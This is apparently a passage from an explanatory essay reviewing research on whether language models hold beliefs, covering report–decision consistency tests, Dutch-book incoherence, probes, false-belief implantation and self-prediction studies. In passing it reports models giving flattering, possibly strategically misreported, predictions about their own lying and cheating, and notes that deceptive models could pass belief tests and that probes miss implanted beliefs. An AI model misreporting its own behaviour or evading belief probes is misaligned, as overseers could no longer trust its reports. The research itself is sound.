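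λ(A₁) × EU(A₁) + λ(A₂) × EU(A₂) + … − C(λ)

C is a penalty that depends only on the mix of acts, and it can stop the agent from always taking the best act. One choice of C gives the softmax rule. Another penalizes the agent for departing from a default way of behaving, which resembles how developers train many language models.

The utility of an act can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case. If it could depend on those details, any behaviour could be explained by saying that the agent wants to do whatever it does with each patient, as in the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's three odd explanations. No behaviour would then count against any report.

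The first test is whether the agent's decisions contain information about the truth that its reports leave out. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. If it really believes the chance is 30% for every patient, it has no grounds for treating them differently, so only chance separates the two groups and about the same share of each should turn out to be ill. If 20 of the 40 are ill (50%) but only 10 of the 60 (17%), the model's decisions used information that its reports omitted. A model can pass this test even if its reports are inaccurate. If 60% of the patients in each group were ill, the reported 30% would be far too low, but the decisions would add no information to the reports.

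The second test is whether the agent's choices shift in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises. With only two acts, one should become steadily more common and the other less so. If the model can also decline to decide, it may do so most often at middling probabilities, so the rate of declining rises and then falls. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each act a value d, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. For example, ruling the disease out might have a d of 0, declining 0.5 and diagnosing 1. The average d of the acts chosen should rise with the reported probability.

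| Reported probability | Rules it out | Declines | Diagnoses it | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.83 |

The researchers don't know what each act is worth to the model, so they check whether any values of d make the average rise. The model fails the test only if none do.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that passes both tests behaves, in the cases tested, exactly as some near-rational agent with the reported beliefs would. They stress that this establishes little about what the agent really believes. Suppose a model's real degrees of belief are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but it always reports half of each. Its reports of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 still distinguish the same groups of patients and put them in the same order, so the model would pass. A deceptive model could pass in the same way, and so could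 one whose state-dependent utilities hid its real degrees of belief.

The tests are just as permissive about the model's preferences. Because d can take any values, a model that diagnosed the disease more often when the disease was less likely would also pass the second test, with a d of 0 for diagnosing and 1 for ruling out. It would look like an agent that wanted to get diagnoses wrong. So only failing the tests is strong evidence, because it shows that no near-rational agent, whatever its preferences, could hold the reported beliefs and act as the model does.

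### Sixteen failures, mostly small

Yamin and colleagues tried this on four medical tasks. Two used real patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used simulated patients, drawn from probability models that an expert in children's medicine had built for the causes of fever and persistent crying. The researchers used 200 cases for each task and repeated every question five times. The language models were GPT-5, with its reasoning (text that a model generates for itself before it answers) set to high and to minimal, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that stating a number couldn't influence the choice.

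All 16 pairings of model setting and task failed the first test. The researchers measured how much the reports left out by training one statistical program to predict who was ill from the reports alone, and another to predict it from the reports and the model's decisions. The first column shows how much adding the decisions reduced the prediction error, averaged over the four tasks. The second column shows the result of the other test, which is the smallest rise in average d from one level of report to the next. A negative number would mean failing that test.

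| Model | Reduction in error | Smallest rise in d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

In half of the 16 pairings, knowing the decision reduced the error by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. The reduction was large in some other pairings, which the averages obscure. On heart disease, it was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1. On diabetes, it was about 30% for Llama.

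The models did better on the second test. In nine pairings the choices clearly shifted as they should, and in six more they were consistent with a flat stretch somewhere but not with a reversal. Only Llama, on the fever task, clearly violated the condition, with a margin of −0.011 on a scale that runs down to −1. The two tests can also produce very different results for the same pairing. Llama's choices about crying children followed its reports more steadily than any other model's did on any task, but on one of the two measures, its decisions there also contained the most information missing from its reports.

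A model can fail the first test without concealing anything. It may round its estimate to 0.3 when it reports and use something closer to 0.34 when it decides. Or it may reason about the patient separately in each conversation and reach slightly different estimates. In either case, an observer would learn something from the decision that wasn't in the report. Wolff and Folli's participants could likewise be sincere and sensible while using a different number each time.

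### One number behind sixteen answers

If a single answer measures a belief imperfectly, it makes sense to collect many. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief about a case as a hidden number that each of its answers reflects with some error. If so, someone who estimates that number from a few answers should be able to predict the others.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the question was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was a werewolf. Players in this game have secret roles and argue about whom to eliminate. The models read transcripts of real games as one player would have seen them. In the third domain, the models read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

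Each of nine models answered 16 questions about every case. In three of them, the model gave a probability, first as a number, then as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and then as one of five ranges. In another, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other 12, it made the decision under stated conditions, such as a rule to screen anyone whose probability of disease was at least 10%.

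Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability a model states is on average equal to the hidden number z, and that its chance of saying yes to each decision rises with z according to

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The value of β, which must be positive, determines how sharply the model's choices change, and α and β together fix the threshold at which yes becomes more likely than no. Suppose the threshold for screening is 0.2 and β is 4. The model would then recommend screening 4% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2 and 90% of the time when z is 0.3. The curve has to be this simple for the exercise to mean anything, because one number could encode any pattern of answers at all if the curves could take any shape.

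The researchers fitted the curves for each model on most of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. They estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers. One of their measures, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

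Smolin and Wilder also tested the method on new kinds of question by leaving a whole domain, one way of wording the decisions, or both out of the fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the left-out decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

Giving each case a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. It should have if these models used one body of information to state probabilities and another to make decisions, so this is some evidence that they don't.

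For the best models, an observer hardly needs all 16 questions. Asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power above guessing that the other answers gave together. If the full set had a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, the single answer would have at least 0.86. Smolin and Wilder also repeated a version of Yamin and colleagues' first test with the hidden number in place of the single report. For highly capable models, little information was left over in the decisions, below 5% on their relative measure. This fits the suggestion that noise in the reports caused some of the earlier failures. But the tasks and models were different, and the hidden number had an advantage because it was estimated partly from the decisions being tested.

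A sceptic could explain most of these results without attributing a belief to the model. Sixteen separate calculators could each score a kidney patient by age and blood pressure and then answer one of the questions. Their answers would correlate because they all use the same patient profile, and one hidden number would predict them well. An interpretationist can reply that a system whose behaviour fits a belief this well has that belief, however it is built. A representationalist would ask whether anything inside the model carries the number from one answer to the next. Smolin and Wilder claim only that describing capable models as having beliefs is useful for predicting what they do.

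### The same decision in three wordings

The 12 decisions with stated conditions came in matched sets of three. In one version, the model was told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In another, it was told that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person. In the third, it was offered a bet that would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. For an agent that maximises expected points, the threshold for taking this bet is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, as in the footbridge example. Here that is 1 / (2 + 1), or one third, so all three versions have the same threshold. The other sets had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

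The researchers estimated the threshold each model actually used. Of the three models they describe in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, and the wording made little difference. Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

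People's choices also change when the same options are described differently, and we still attribute beliefs to them. Within each wording, the weaker models still said yes more often as the hidden number rose. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model has something like a degree of belief but doesn't reliably turn it into a probability and apply the rule it was given. The extra caution about bets could also reflect a dislike of risk, which is a preference rather than a belief.

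Other evidence also suggests that models have their own preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second study by Yamin and others, in which models tended to revert to their own preferences when a user had specified different ones. An observer who assumed the model was using the user's preferences would then misread the model's beliefs, just as one who didn't know about the rival would misread the traveller's warning.

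### The model or one run of it

When thousands of people use the same language model at once, each conversation is a separate run. The runs share everything the model learned in training, but each works from its own text, including any reasoning it has generated so far. It is therefore unclear whether the belief belongs to the model, a single run, or something in between, such as a character that the model plays in many conversations.

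To test this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without settling on a number. From the end of each piece of reasoning, they started five new runs and asked for a probability in each, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. If a model had one belief about each case regardless of its reasoning, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning would be no closer to each other than to the other answers about that case.

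Answers that continued from the same piece of reasoning were a good deal closer. Typically, about half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one run's reasoning about a game of Werewolf focuses on how quickly a player joined an accusation, and another's on how sensible that player's advice was. Runs that continue from the first might give probabilities around 0.6, and runs that continue from the second around 0.4. The finding concerns only the share of the variation, so the amount could still be small if a model's answers to a case were all close together.

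A further experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning for each case, and the models answered all 16 questions after each one. Answers from the same run predicted each other better than answers from different runs did, sometimes much better. This is harder to explain with the 16 calculators, because only the reasoning differed between runs of a case, not the patient's profile. Answers from different runs also predicted each other to some extent, so the runs had much in common.

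Attributing beliefs to both the model and the run helps with prediction. People's estimates can also change as they think, like those of Wolff and Folli's football fan, but a model can have many different estimates at once.

In the medical tests, Yamin and colleagues had to use separate conversations for the report and the decision, because a model that has just stated a number may choose an act to fit it. But this meant comparing one run's report with another run's decision, so some of the mismatch could come from differences between runs, even if the report and decision would have matched within each run.

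### Bets against the stated probability

An earlier study found far less agreement between what models report and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence both by asking for it and by reading the probability that the model assigned to "true" rather than "false" as its next word. Then they gave the model the market's probability and some money to bet with, and told it to maximise either its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its winnings.

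Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.7 and the market's probability is 0.4, so that a ticket paying $1 costs 40 cents. The model should buy. To maximise expected winnings it should stake all its money, and to maximise the logarithm it should stake

(0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

or half of it. Most of the models could work out the best bet for something like a fair coin. On the real questions, however, no model bet on the side that its stated confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, under either goal and either measure of confidence. The GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the goal was the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the ideal on average than if they had never bet at all.

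Each model mostly chose the same side under both goals, so the bets weren't random. The models may have changed their beliefs before betting. They apparently stated their confidence before seeing the market's probability, and the betting instructions stressed that the market was fair. A model that accepted this and adopted the market's figure would expect to gain nothing from either side, so its choice would reveal little about its earlier belief. Moving only part of the way towards the market's figure wouldn't explain the reversals, because a model that went from 0.7 to 0.5 should still have bought at 0.4.

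The results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should change its less confident answers more readily. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly consistent, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured its confidence by its next-word probabilities, so by that measure it tended to keep its less confident answers and change its more confident ones. It scored 0.64 on the same questions when they measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and counting how often the same answer came up.

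Neither number is necessarily the belief that guides the model's behaviour. Pal and colleagues find this explanation convincing, but also think it plausible that the models have no fixed confidence for any method to find, and suspect that both explanations are partly true. They recommend judging a measure of confidence by how well it predicts the model's actions, as well as by how well it matches the facts. On average, stated confidence matched the models' accuracy almost as well as repeated asking did, but it was much worse at predicting which answers the models would defend.

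A model should decline to answer when it is unsure and the penalty for a wrong answer is high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was often informative, but that they kept answering even when the penalties were high. They would have done better by following a simple rule based on their stated confidence. A model like this could still pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because those tests allow a model to be indifferent to penalties.

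A report can also predict behaviour well without being a good guide to the truth. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give each answer to a user or withhold it. Their stated confidence was more closely related to their commitment to an answer than to whether it was right. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the finding may not apply to models that do.

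### Making a sure profit from a model's forecasts

All the questions about each of Smolin and Wilder's cases concerned one event, such as whether the patient has kidney disease. A belief state has to cover many events, and its probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can use them to construct a Dutch book, a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The traveller who lost 30 cents on two equivalent tickets lost it to a Dutch book.

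Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for such bets in models' forecasts of share prices. They showed a model 60 days of a company's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. There were four basic ranges, which can be combined into 14 different events, and the model got each question in a separate conversation. In one especially incoherent set of answers, it gave these probabilities:

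- 0.4000 for a small fall
- 0.3833 for a small rise
- 0.8167 for one or the other

The first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who buys a third of a $1 ticket on each of the first two events, and sells a third of a ticket on the last, collects (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 1.1 cents. If the price moves a little in either direction, they win as much on the tickets they bought as they owe on the one they sold. If it moves a lot, no ticket pays, so they keep the 1.1 cents in every case.

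For each set of forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of bets. This profit is zero if the forecasts are coherent. Otherwise, it equals the smallest adjustment that would make them coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Across 100 combinations of company and date, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The 15 models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

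Most of the other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Its incoherence grew when the researchers added questions that linked two companies or several days. It also grew when they added an irrelevant note from the user, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning. A note saying that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70% had one of the largest effects. The incoherence wasn't mainly random, because 95% of the model's answers were identical all five times. It almost disappeared when one question listed all 14 events together.

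This study is the most up-to-date of the four main ones because its 15 models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't test whether the models act on their forecasts. Smolin and Wilder did test this, but their newest models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and they included no Claude or Gemini models. None of the four teams tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which all appeared in September 2026. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more predictable, so these three might be even more predictable, but that is a guess.

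### One belief for each question

A model can be incoherent in Andrews and Sarkar's sense and still behave as Smolin and Wilder describe. Suppose the model that gave the three probabilities above also had to decide whether to accept various bets on each event. It might accept exactly the bets that are worthwhile at 0.40 for a small fall, 0.38 for a small rise, and 0.82 for either. An observer could then predict every decision about an event from a single probability, and could also make a sure profit by combining bets with the model on all three events.

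Yamin and colleagues found something like this in their medical tasks. A degree of belief that a patient is ill should equal the average of what it would be if some further fact were true and if it were false, weighted by how likely that fact is. If a patient has a 30% chance of being a smoker, and the probability of disease is 0.2 for smokers and 0.1 for others, then

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13

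Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, then supplied the remaining measurements and asked again. The new probabilities were far from what Bayes' rule required, given the models' other answers. Every model's answers typically broke the rule by much more than those of a statistical program trained on the true frequencies. For most models, the new probabilities were also worse predictions than the ones made with less information, though the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first. Models that did well on the two tests of reports and decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

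An access table, with a row for each question, describes this pattern well. GPT-OSS-120B came close to Elga and Rayo's local coherence when it saw all 14 events together, but its answers fitted together less well when it considered the events one at a time. Smolin and Wilder keep the table from fitting any possible set of answers by giving each row a single number, which has to predict many different answers, including answers to kinds of question not used in the fitting.

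The probability a model gives for one question may be a poor guide to its answers or decisions on a related one. For example, a model might give a patient a 0.5 chance of having one of two diseases that can't occur together, and a 0.3 chance of having the first. A doctor could subtract to get 0.2 for the second, but the model might recommend treatment as if the second disease's chance were 0.3. Asking about the second disease directly, or listing all the possibilities in one question, would be safer.

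## What language models represent inside and say about themselves

Smolin and Wilder could predict most of a capable model's answers about a patient from a single number, but sixteen separate calculators might have produced the same pattern. To find out whether a model contains anything like that number, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a question into an answer.

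A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers, which also carry information from earlier words to later ones. The model uses the final list for the last word to compute a probability for every possible next word. Researchers can record all of these numbers and change any of them, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

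### How a probe works

A probe is a small separate program used to predict one piece of information from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers show the model many statements they know to be true or false and record the activations at one layer. They then look for a formula that separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

Suppose each statement produced only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, instead of thousands. A probe might compute

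score = x₁ − x₂

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

If "Paris is in France" produces activations of 3 and 1, the score is 2 and the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true. If "Paris is in Spain" produces 1 and 3, the probe gives 0.12. Because the probe uses the activations and not the words, it can do well on new statements only if the activations for true and false statements differ in some regular way.

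That difference might not be truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that were over 80% accurate on statements of common facts, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would score about 50%. The probes may have detected something like whether "Paris", "capital" and "France" usually go together. Other properties are even harder to separate from truth, such as being true and easy to check online.

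A probe can also find the right information in a place where the model doesn't use it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use those bones to answer when asked their age. Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing the activations and checking how its output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that information.

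Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits together logically and stays the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output.

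Each criterion is a matter of degree. Requiring accuracy resembles the principle of charity, since we start by assuming that the model is right about obvious things. The reason for requiring uniformity is more practical. A model might track truth differently for every subject, and then nobody could read its beliefs about a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that positive and negative sentences about cities seemed to need different probes.

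### A model looking for a key

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate a model's beliefs from its goals and actions. They had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, play a game on a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. On each turn it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasoned in text, then moved left, right, up or down.

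The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its preferences from its moves by giving each situation a value and adjusting the values until a softmax rule best predicted the moves. They did both separately for moves the model made immediately and moves it made after reasoning.

They could then calculate how much value the model lost by making a move, given its own beliefs. In an invented example, the probe gives a 60% chance that the model thinks it is in cell A and a 40% chance that it thinks it is in cell B. The table shows the value of the position each move would lead to.

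| Move | From cell A | From cell B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Right | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Left or down | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

If the model knew its cell, it would go up from A and right from B, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Suppose it goes up, which is worth 6. Its expected regret is 9.2 − 6 = 3.2, and this has two parts:

- The belief-action gap is 6.8 − 6 = 0.8, because going right was the best move given what the model believed.
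- The value of better information is 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4, because even the best move under uncertainty is worth less than always knowing which cell it is in.

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions. They also reported results for the 762 decisions in situations that were not in the probes' training data.

| Average | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | New situations, before | New situations, after |
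|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The gap fell by over 40% across all decisions. Okcu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs. But the beliefs decoded by the probes also became less precise. In new situations, the probes placed the model in the exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after.

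The estimated preferences are the weakest part of this argument. They predicted 29% of the model's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after it, while random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. The model's moves before reasoning also heavily favoured some directions, so always guessing the most common one might have worked as well. A gap appears only when the estimated preferences and beliefs favour a different move from the one the model made. If the preferences are wrong, a model that acts perfectly on its beliefs will still show a gap. Some of the fall in the gap from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore have occurred only because the researchers estimated the model's preferences better after it had reasoned.

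The gap can also shrink without any change in the model if the probe becomes less certain. Suppose the model in the example goes right while in cell A. If the probe assigns A a probability of 100%, the gap is 10 − 6 = 4. If it assigns A only 60%, going right counts as the best move and the gap is 0. The probes did become less certain after reasoning. In new situations, a rise in the value of better information offset most of the fall in the gap, so total regret hardly changed.

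The model may still be tracking its position when a probe recovers that position only roughly. The later probes read only the last three words or word parts of the reasoning, but the model can also draw on everything before them. When Okcu and colleagues asked it directly about walls in 15 situations, it always answered correctly, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction.

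### What moves the model

Other results from the grid are better evidence that the model's mistakes don't all come from false beliefs. In three cases the model walked into a wall although, when the researchers asked, it correctly said the way was blocked. Three selected cases can't show how common this is, and the question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had overlooked, like a reminder about the power cut.

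The researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning, made it choose a move and asked about walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with at least one of its six answers about its surroundings becoming right or wrong. It switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed right in 66 of those cases. These failures look more like bad planning than false belief, since someone can know where every nearby wall is and still misjudge the route.

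Changing the text of the model's reasoning strongly affected its choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the start of its reasoning from a different turn, it put a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 on the move that matched that reasoning, and less than 0.17 on its original move. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice also usually changed its choice, though less often when it was already confident.

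Changing the activations had much less effect. A probe applied to the activations near the end of a stretch of reasoning could predict fairly well how decided the model was. But when the researchers pushed those activations towards a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 words or word parts with those from another turn produced the other turn's move in about 21% of cases at best.

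The edits gave little evidence that the model uses the information in these activations, but Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might have worked. The information may be spread over many words and layers, so the model could still make the same move after a few of them are changed.

### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork about what a model believes by teaching it something false and watching what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried three methods: stating the claim in the instructions at the start of a conversation, editing the parts of the model linked to the claim, and training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that took the claim for granted.

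They first tested whether the model used the fact when not asked about it directly. For example, they asked it to write a program for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The instructions and the training on documents generally worked, except with the most absurd facts, but the direct edits mostly failed.

Instructions and documents produced different results when the researchers questioned the model. They told it that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in passages that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. A model with instructions often gave the fact up, while a model trained on documents usually defended it, sometimes citing supporting details from the invented documents. Giving another trained model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason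 made little difference.

A model that follows its instructions about cakes until someone challenges them resembles the lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in court without believing it. Researchers have since trained models specifically to believe the claims in their instructions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that this training works better than instructions alone, but that the resulting beliefs hold up less well under repeated challenges than beliefs from training on documents.

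Even training on documents did not reliably make models believe claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. An access table would therefore need separate rows for solving problems and criticising texts.

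Slocum and colleagues also used probes. An ordinary truth probe usually classified the false fact as true after either instructions or training on documents. It couldn't distinguish a claim the model would defend from one it would soon abandon, so a probe reading of "true" is weak evidence of lasting belief. Using a smaller model, the researchers then trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real facts. These flagged most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training on documents. Flagging a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference instead.

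### What would count as believing it

Philosophers disagree about what these results show, partly because they want different things from a theory of belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press. On this view, the model passes on what people have written, and even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from their words. They think this view has trouble explaining cases where a model seems to introduce a new name for a new thing. An interpretationist can explain such cases by saying that the model has beliefs and intentions.

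On this view, the oven program, the budget and the defence under questioning are direct evidence that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F. Probes might help predict what the model will do next, but no particular part of the model has to represent the belief. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism also allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, and that having beliefs in this sense doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

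Herrmann and Levinstein would also want to look inside the model. They accept that many theories of belief don't require this, but argue that behaviour is poor evidence of what language models believe, because the models can't receive the money from a bet and may not have preferences. In 2024 they also described models as having very limited behaviour and no long-term plans, but that reason is weaker now that models use tools and carry out long tasks. To satisfy them in the cake example, researchers would need to find a representation that meets the four standards, then weaken it and see whether the model went back to 350°F. They say it would be much less useful to speak of models as having beliefs if no model had such representations.

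Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories based on the information an internal state carries, its causes and its structure. Someone could accept this and still doubt that a model has beliefs, because a state can represent an oven's temperature without guiding what the model does.

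Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan as saying that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and believing truths often helped them do so. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

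That reply shows only that a predictor could have beliefs. Someone who shares Shanahan's caution can say that the cake model has learned to continue texts from a world where cakes bake at 450°F. More text of the same kind, however consistent, wouldn't answer this objection. But the objection is about a model on its own, and it is weaker against a larger system that sets a real oven to 450°F, finds a burnt cake and lowers the temperature, because that system checks what it has learned against something other than text.

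### Asking a model about itself

Researchers can check a model's predictions about its own behaviour against what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with 12 models in *Strangers to Themselves*, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Nine tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating on tasks. In one, a user objected after the model answered an exam question correctly. The researchers measured how often the model gave up its right answer in each subject, and asked it to predict those rates.

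They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and compared each model's behaviour with other models' answers. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's behaviour.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
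| Its answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The models' predictions seem to reflect some information about how AI systems behave, but little that is specific to themselves. Records of their own behaviour on other parts of a test didn't help much either. With these records, a model's predictions reached 0.19, while a separate model given the same records reached 0.28.

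Some of the tests couldn't have revealed much self-knowledge because the models behaved so similarly. For example, they mostly agreed about which exam subjects were hard. The models differed much more on two tests of how they work as agents, and there their answers about themselves scored higher than their answers about agents in general (0.11 versus −0.09 on one test and 0.22 versus 0.02 on the other). But other models' answers about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21 on those tests, so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The models also saw only the opening situation, which makes a long interaction hard to predict.

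Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. On the tests of harmful behaviour, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. More advanced models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, though the results don't rule out a small improvement.

A model that wrongly denies that it would give in to pressure may believe what it says. People also misjudge how they would behave, as Schwitzgebel did about his family and his work. But the model could also know that it would give in and deny it because that answer looks better. Blandfort and Pawar say that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. They also tried to teach four models about themselves by training each one on records of its own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour,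 so each model partly learned to describe how it used to behave.

A model's account of itself and its behaviour can nevertheless change together. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions expressing one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. On a questionnaire about other matters, including how to cope with problems and explain events, the models chose replies that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

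Some models had learned the reactions of someone incapable, and others had learned the opposite reactions. The first group was also about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions that they had previously answered correctly. The training examples didn't teach this directly, so a natural explanation is that one belief affects many kinds of behaviour. The models' judgements about other people, including someone who never appeared in the training, changed by similar amounts, so the evidence doesn't show that this belief is specifically about the self. The training may have taught the models a low or high opinion of people's abilities in general.

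### General principles and particular choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular cases. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions on topics such as morality, risk and fairness, with ten wordings of each, and paired them with specific situations. They asked each question in a separate conversation.

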